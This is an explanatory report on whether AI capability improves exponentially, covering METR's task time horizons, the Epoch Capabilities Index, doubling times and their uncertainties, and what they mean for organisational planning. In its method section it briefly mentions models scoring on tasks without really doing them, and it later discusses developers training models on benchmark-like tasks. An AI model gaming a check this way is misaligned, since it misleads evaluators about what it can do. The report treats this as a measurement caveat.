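# Exponential improvement in AI capability, and whether organisations can plan for it

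## What does it mean to say that AI improves exponentially?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and so does a colony of bacteria for a while. Many researchers and company heads now say that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving exponentially, meaning that some measure of what the best systems can do has been doubling every few months for years. The usual precedent is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and later revised the period to two years. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than 50 years.

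The best-known advocate of the claim is Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He wrote that its continuation "is not certain, but now has a decade-long track record supporting it". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the large AI companies. Amodei has a product to sell, but he also told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, that the growth is a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

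The claim that AI improves exponentially is often accompanied by a slogan from *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026): "This is the worst AI you will ever use." The slogan is a much weaker claim, because any improvement, fast or slow, would make it true. Calling the improvement exponential is a claim about its rate, so supporting it requires a measured quantity.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

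The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, computer code and other output. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given date.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An *AI agent* is a model joined to software that lets it act. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, calls this software a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a scaffold that gives the model tools and manages a loop in which the model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until it finishes or runs out of budget. With a chatbot of early 2024, Mollick would have had to guide the work on his charts step by step. In October 2026 he typed a couple of sentences, one agent set others to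 work, and within minutes they finished work that would have taken him hours.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It reaches *saturation* when models score so high that it no longer separates them. Cotra (2026) describes a benchmark close to saturation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Few tasks in the set were too long for the model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Opus 4.6 might have been hard to distinguish from a model two or three times as strong.

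### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a system can handle tasks that take a person one hour. If it gains an hour each year, it will handle tasks of two, three and four hours after one, two and three years. This is linear growth, because the same amount is added each time. Growth is exponential if the length doubles each year instead, reaching two, four and eight hours over the same period. Both systems handle two-hour tasks after the first year, so the two kinds of growth can't be told apart at that point.

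People usually state an exponential rate as a *doubling time*. For planning, the more convenient number is the *annual growth factor*, by which the quantity multiplies in a year. If the doubling time is d months, a year holds 12/d doublings, and so

annual growth factor = 2^(12/d).

Published measurements give three doubling times. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of question models can answer without writing out intermediate reasoning has doubled about every 12 months since 2019. For software tasks, where models can use tools and write out their reasoning, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, from 2019 to 2025. The most recent figure is 3.6 months, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

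| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 1,024 times |

The largest factor is five times the smallest in the first column of results and 128 times the smallest in the last. Shortening an already short doubling time also has a larger effect than one might expect. Going from four months to three raises the annual factor from 8 to 16.

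An ordinary chart can make steady exponential growth look like a sudden change. With the bottom row drawn to scale, the first two years look almost flat and the third rises steeply, even though the growth rate is the same throughout. A chart that stopped a year earlier would show the same bend a year earlier. A *logarithmic scale* avoids this by giving equal space to equal factors, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that starts at A and multiplies by g each year equals A × g^t after t years. Its logarithm is log A + t × log g, which is the equation of a straight line whose starting height depends on A and whose slope depends only on g. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, was referring to a line on this kind of chart when she told a reporter, in an article carried by The Star, that her team had not expected "such a straight line".

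The height and slope of a trend line can be wrong independently of each other. If a laboratory overstates every measurement by half, the whole line moves up but its slope doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant. One possible bias, that stronger people tried the harder tasks, could change the doubling time too, but the data to test it are not public. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip accordingly advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve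 more than the current point on it.

The advice is sound, but a 10% error in the slope matters more than it seems to. If a doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10% in either direction, the growth factor is between 8 and 13 over one year and between roughly 550 and 2,200 over three years.

### Ten times what?

Press reports often don't say which quantity is improving exponentially. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured the length of certain software tasks that AI systems could do. Whether a system that can do tasks twice as long is twice as good is a separate question that probably has no answer.

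Saying that AI has become "ten times better", or that it improves exponentially, requires a scale with a true zero, and AI capability has none. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the problem using temperature. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Ratios of temperature make sense only on a scale such as Kelvin, which has a true zero. Test scores don't solve the problem, even though 20% is double 10%, because a score of zero seldom means complete inability, 100% seldom means complete mastery, and the steps between need not be equal. For example, a pupil who gets six sums out of ten right is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

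Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Lewis compares two well-known charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's chart of task lengths curves upward. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same chart with a different vertical axis. On METR's test set, each additional 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of task length, so a steady rise in the share solved is also an exponential rise in task length.

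He also argues that treating capability as proportional to task length leads to an absurd result. By the estimates he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, managed tasks of 719 minutes. That one update would then have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

This rules out "AI is ten times better" as a statement about capability in general, but not claims about particular quantities. Hours, dollars and the odds of winning a game all have true zeros, and anyone can check whether they have multiplied by ten. Such claims are also more useful to someone deciding what to buy or whom to hire, provided the quantity is closely related to the work. Different quantities change at different rates. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the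 exponential trend persisted on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### A smooth line made of uneven steps

The AI capability people can use depends on which models developers have released, and those arrive at irregular intervals with gains of irregular size. In METR's January 2026 estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes. OpenAI's o3 followed in April at 121 minutes, a doubling in under two months. Claude Opus 4, released in May, was lower, at 101. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 in November. A plot of the best model available on each day therefore rises in steps, and the straight trend line is a summary fitted afterwards.

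A single release can be far off the trend. The next release, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised METR's estimate of task length from about five hours to about 12. A seven-month doubling time would have put it at about six and a half hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time at about eight. Part of the excess may be measurement error, because the interval around the 12-hour estimate is wide. But a buyer who inferred the pace from that release alone would have got a doubling time of two months, or more than 60-fold growth a year, and one who compared o3 with Opus 4 would have concluded that progress had stopped. A customer tied to one developer sees even larger and less frequent jumps.

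### Curves that flatten

Few things grow exponentially for ever. Bacteria run out of food, and a new product runs out of new buyers. Such growth tends to follow an *S-curve*, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is 99% of its original value. At 10% it is still 90%, so a doubling time of 3.6 months has lengthened only to four months, a change that noisy data would easily hide.

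Growth on a logistic curve can slow quickly. If a quantity initially doubles every 3.6 months, it takes a little over 11 months to rise from 10% of its ceiling to 50%. It grows fivefold in that time, whereas it would have grown ninefold if the exponential growth had continued. Over the following 11 months, it less than doubles.

METR found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, fitted poorly. METR explains that this is because the data contained no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The exponential's good fit is therefore evidence about the years it covers, but it cannot show how far away a ceiling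 is or rule one out. Percentage scores are an exception because their ceiling is known to be 100%, and they must flatten as they approach it, however fast the models improve.

### Committing now for a later date

This matters to organisations because they sign contracts for a year or more, set annual budgets and hire people who take months to become productive. In doing so, they bet on what AI tools will be able to do later. The Star reports that hundreds of billions of dollars have been spent on data centres and chips in the hope that METR's curve keeps rising, and that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

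Plausible rates vary widely. In a January 2026 interview, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), Amodei put the doubling time of cognitive ability at 4 to 12 months, "depending on the metric". By the formula above, ability would grow by a factor of 2 to 8 in a year, and 8 to 512 over a three-year contract. The improvement in a customer's own work may be smaller. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark curves greatly overstate that improvement.

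A firm can get the growth rate right and the date wrong, and under exponential growth a small error in the date is a large error in the amount. According to notes on another interview, *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, Amodei says an AI company that buys its computing power one year too early can go bankrupt even if it was right about the trend. If demand grows tenfold a year, a company that builds a year too early has paid for ten times the capacity it can use, while one that builds a year too late can serve only a tenth of its customers.

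## How is the length of task that AI can complete measured, and how fast is it growing?

METR's doubling times come from a method it published in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses a model's ability in working time, a unit that means something outside the test. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

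The hours in a model's time horizon describe the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point summarises the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 110 minutes for o3, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

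### Choosing tasks and timing people

The original set had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour research problems in machine learning. METR wrote the other 66, which take one to 30 seconds, so it could also measure models from before 2023.

One of the shortest tasks, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, using only examples as a guide, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every attempt. Where the score is a number, METR sets a pass mark at human level, so each attempt counts as a success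 or a failure.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system where every fix exposes another problem.

METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and timed them. They had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes an hour and the other takes four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using the ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

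### From pass rates to a horizon

Next, METR runs each model on each task about eight times in the original study and six in more recent work. Its staff look for runs in which the model got the score without really doing the task, and correct the results.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, fitted separately for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

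Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. The curve describes one model at one date, so although it has the same S shape as growth that levels off, it doesn't indicate whether progress will slow.

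Take an invented model with a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The formula gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure, so the exponent's size must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 240 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

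A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. When a model has just failed a task at its 50% horizon, users should therefore expect its chance of succeeding on a second try to be below 50%.

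### From horizons to a growth rate

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Suppose three hypothetical models come out in January, September and the following January, with horizons of 30, 120 and 240 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 4.9, 6.9 and 7.9, a rise of three in 12 months. Each rise of one is a doubling, so the doubling time is four months. Real points scatter around the line, and the fit minimises the sum of their squared distances from it.

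The method uses release dates only at this stage. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates the horizons without them, so it does not build in the exponential trend.

METR calculates confidence intervals by resampling its data. It randomly draws task families, tasks within them and runs of those tasks, then recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how much the result would change if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind, but it doesn't account for errors in the human completion times, or for the possibility that the tasks people care about are of a different kind.

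### The results so far

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The revised paper, which includes o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, or growth of between 2.9 and 4.6 times a year. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly 12 doublings. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that growth had sped up, but their evidence came from only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

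In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks in place of 170. It had more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The new set gave shorter doubling times for recent years:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, 228 tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with older estimates for the earliest models |
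| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. On the larger set, a doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6 times a year, 131 days means 6.9 times, and 89 days means 17 times.

Estimates for single models remained imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268) to 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729), and even the narrower interval runs from under three hours to over 12. Within months, the new task set was also too easy. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

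METR's next update, in November 2026, added tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press article, gave a looser figure of about a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a work week means 40 hours, growing from 27 to 40 hours would take about two months at the reported rate.

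A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days for growth since 2023. The November figure is therefore only weak evidence that growth sped up during 2026, and it gives no sign of a slowdown.

A growth rate is only meaningful if it comes from models measured on the same scale, so comparing the headline hours from different METR updates can be misleading. For example, the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, but METR used different tasks for the two figures, and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

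### How much the choice of tasks matters

When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had also switched to new testing software, but running the same tasks on the old and new software produced only small differences. It concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

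When there are few long tasks, a handful of them can greatly change the estimated horizon. In a second note, on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and it fell from just under 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where the average success rate on four tasks had risen from 25% with Opus 4.5 to 97% with Opus 4.6. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

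The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate when a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks tested. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. The logistic formula treats success on very short tasks as nearly certain, so even occasional failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few long tasks to constrain it. In the other fits METR tried, the horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

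METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that the assumption is roughly right over most of the range, but that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

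A trend that starts in 2023 begins with GPT-4, at a task length of about four minutes, and passes through the flat stretch on its way to several hours. Part of that rise probably reflects less improvement than the same number of doublings would higher up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their own estimates of ability, which do not convert difficulty into human time, almost matched METR's chart when plotted and rescaled.

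Time horizons can be very different outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR later summarised the horizons for visual computer use as 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A horizon in hours is therefore incomplete without the kind of work it refers to.

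### Weak human timings

Every time horizon depends on figures for how long the tasks take people, and these figures are least reliable for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole set had expert estimates instead of measured times.

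Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist labour. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks.

The measured times are noisy too. METR's modelling note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. This noise widens the intervals and also means that the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look, because the tasks at the top of the list are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. A rough correction for this reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

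Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimated horizons. Nearly half of people's attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and METR left these out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, we know the task would take them longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noise lowers them by about as much, so there is no good reason to think the published horizons are consistently too high or too low.

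METR timed contractors who came to each task with little background, like a new hire. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. A job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of between an hour and 40 minutes and six hours. An organisation that reads a time horizon as hours of work by its own experienced staff will overestimate what the model can do.

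### Is the growth rate sound?

Critics often dismiss the whole chart because the intervals are wide. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* cited the interval then published for Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over 20, and said there was too little data to draw reliable conclusions. This is a reasonable complaint about the estimate for a single model. METR likewise says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

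The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves, because much of the error affects all the models similarly and hardly changes the slope. This would be true, for example, if the sampled tasks happened to be easy for AI. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans widened the intervals around the horizons by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

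The slope is more vulnerable to errors that grow or shrink with task length. For example, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's human times are estimates of how long an engineer would take with a few hours' prior familiarity with the code. They suggest that these estimates were too low mainly for the easiest problems, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the subsequent growth too steep.

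Such an error matters more over a short period than a long one. The time horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the longest tasks really take people half as long as METR recorded, and the times for the short ones are correct, one of those doublings disappears and the doubling time lengthens by about 8%. But the horizon doubled fewer than six times between GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a horizon of around six minutes, and Opus 4.5, so losing one doubling lengthens the doubling time by about a fifth. The long-run rate is therefore much less sensitive to this error than the recent rate, which most people now use. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has made the related point that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks lack measured human times.

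ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. If they do, the bias would work in the opposite direction. Long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the published figure.

It is also unclear whether growth switched to a faster steady rate around 2023 or 2024 or has been accelerating gradually. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the January 2026 data and found that four growth curves fit about equally well. The curves are similar for the past but diverge strongly afterwards, so the choice between them matters mainly for forecasts.

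### Training for the test

Another objection is that companies train their models for this kind of test, a problem that better human timings would not fix. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best on tasks that a computer can score, and a computer can score all of METR's tasks. METR concedes that any task it can grade automatically could also be used for training, and that it is hard to make such tasks more realistic than the ones companies already use.

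Leaked answers seem to be a small part of the problem. Most of METR's tasks are private, and removing the public ones usually changes little. When METR asked about the large drop for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench consists of tasks that involve making a program faster or better, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of this kind.

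Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. If companies do more of it with each new model, horizons on METR's tasks will grow faster than ability at work that can't be turned into a training exercise. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis cannot detect this, because it re-examines only the human times, not the models' successes. Kwa and colleagues did find similar growth on the messier tasks in their set, which had features such as changing conditions or limited resources, but a computer scored those as well. The doubling time is therefore fairly secure for well-specified software tasks with checkable answers, but applying it to other work needs separate evidence.

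Many other benchmarks show similar exponential trends. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI publication, argues that they are not independent checks, because many of them also rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, their tasks are no more realistic, and the leading companies train hard for all of them.

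## Do other measures of AI progress show the same growth?

METR's trend depends on how long tasks take people, and those times are the weakest part of its data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need them because Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark scores alone. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Models often score near the maximum on a benchmark within a year or two, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. It uses item response theory, the same kind of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

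### How the index works

Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts a model's score from these three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) controls how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, because the natural logarithm of the odds is α × (C − D).

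Suppose two invented models take two invented benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 10% |
| Newer model | 80% | 50% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points on it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130. The newer model's odds of success on it are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Since this model is 20 points above the difficulty, the slope is 1.39/20, or 0.07. By the same reasoning, the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.11.

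A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 80%. Its log odds are 1.39, which puts it 1.39/0.11 = 12.6 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at about 163. The formula predicts that it would score 91% on the easy benchmark. Moving from the second model to the third adds 30 percentage points on one benchmark and 11 on the other, so a rise in a single benchmark's score is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

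In this example, four scores exactly determine four unknowns. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and only about 250 unknowns. No set of values reproduces that many scores exactly, so they looked for the values with the smallest total squared error. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. Neither version uses release dates or the amount of computing that went into a model, so the method doesn't build in a steady rise.

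Scores rise much more steeply with capability on some real benchmarks than on others. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. But going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

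### What a single number leaves out

Models have different strengths, but the index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Even so, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average.

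Epoch AI also publishes indices for particular fields. These keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimate the models' capabilities from the benchmarks in one field (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). The model a buyer should prefer can depend on the field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

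The index also has the same faults as the benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can train for particular benchmarks and publish only their best results. Epoch AI runs its own tests, which helps correct for selective publication but not for training to the benchmark. The ECI is therefore a good check on METR's human times, but it provides little evidence about whether the measured gains carry over to ordinary work.

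### The trend and the latest records

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and to the record-setting models without this training. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

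| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals for the newest models extend about three points either way, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is well within that margin, so it doesn't show which model is more capable.

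Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside it at the top of the index. The straight line fitted to models up to June had projected 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The record is therefore at the top of the range, six points above the line, and came about five months earlier than the line projected.

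Some of Fable 5.2's lead over the projection may not be real, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score whenever it adds data. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November newsletter. If all the top scores rose by about three points, half of Fable 5.2's lead would disappear. Comparisons of ECI scores over time are more reliable when all the scores come from the same edition of the index.

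### Has progress sped up?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using models released up to December 2025, also found an acceleration. It fitted a line whose slope could change once, and the best fit put that change in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. This is a 1.85-fold speed-up, but the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

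The two analyses give different estimates of the earlier pace, 6 points and 8, partly because they measure different things. One fits a separate line to each type of model and lets the two lines overlap in time. The other tracks the best model of any type and requires the two parts of its line to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the connected line may start to bend before they appear.

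Ho and colleagues tested how well a similar method detects a change in the pace of progress. In simulated data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A detection could therefore justify a closer look by planners, but not a rewritten budget.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from the second version of WeirdML. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the early data, checks its predictions for the following six months, then adds one more data point and repeats the process. This is a harder test than fitting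 past data, because a flexible curve can fit that data well and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show its exact form.

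WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its trend best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

The acceleration in three of the four measures is weaker evidence than it sounds. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index, and all three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them. The acceleration in those fields looks real, but it is unclear whether AI's progress has also sped up in fields such as legal drafting or management.

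### How a straight line can also be an exponential

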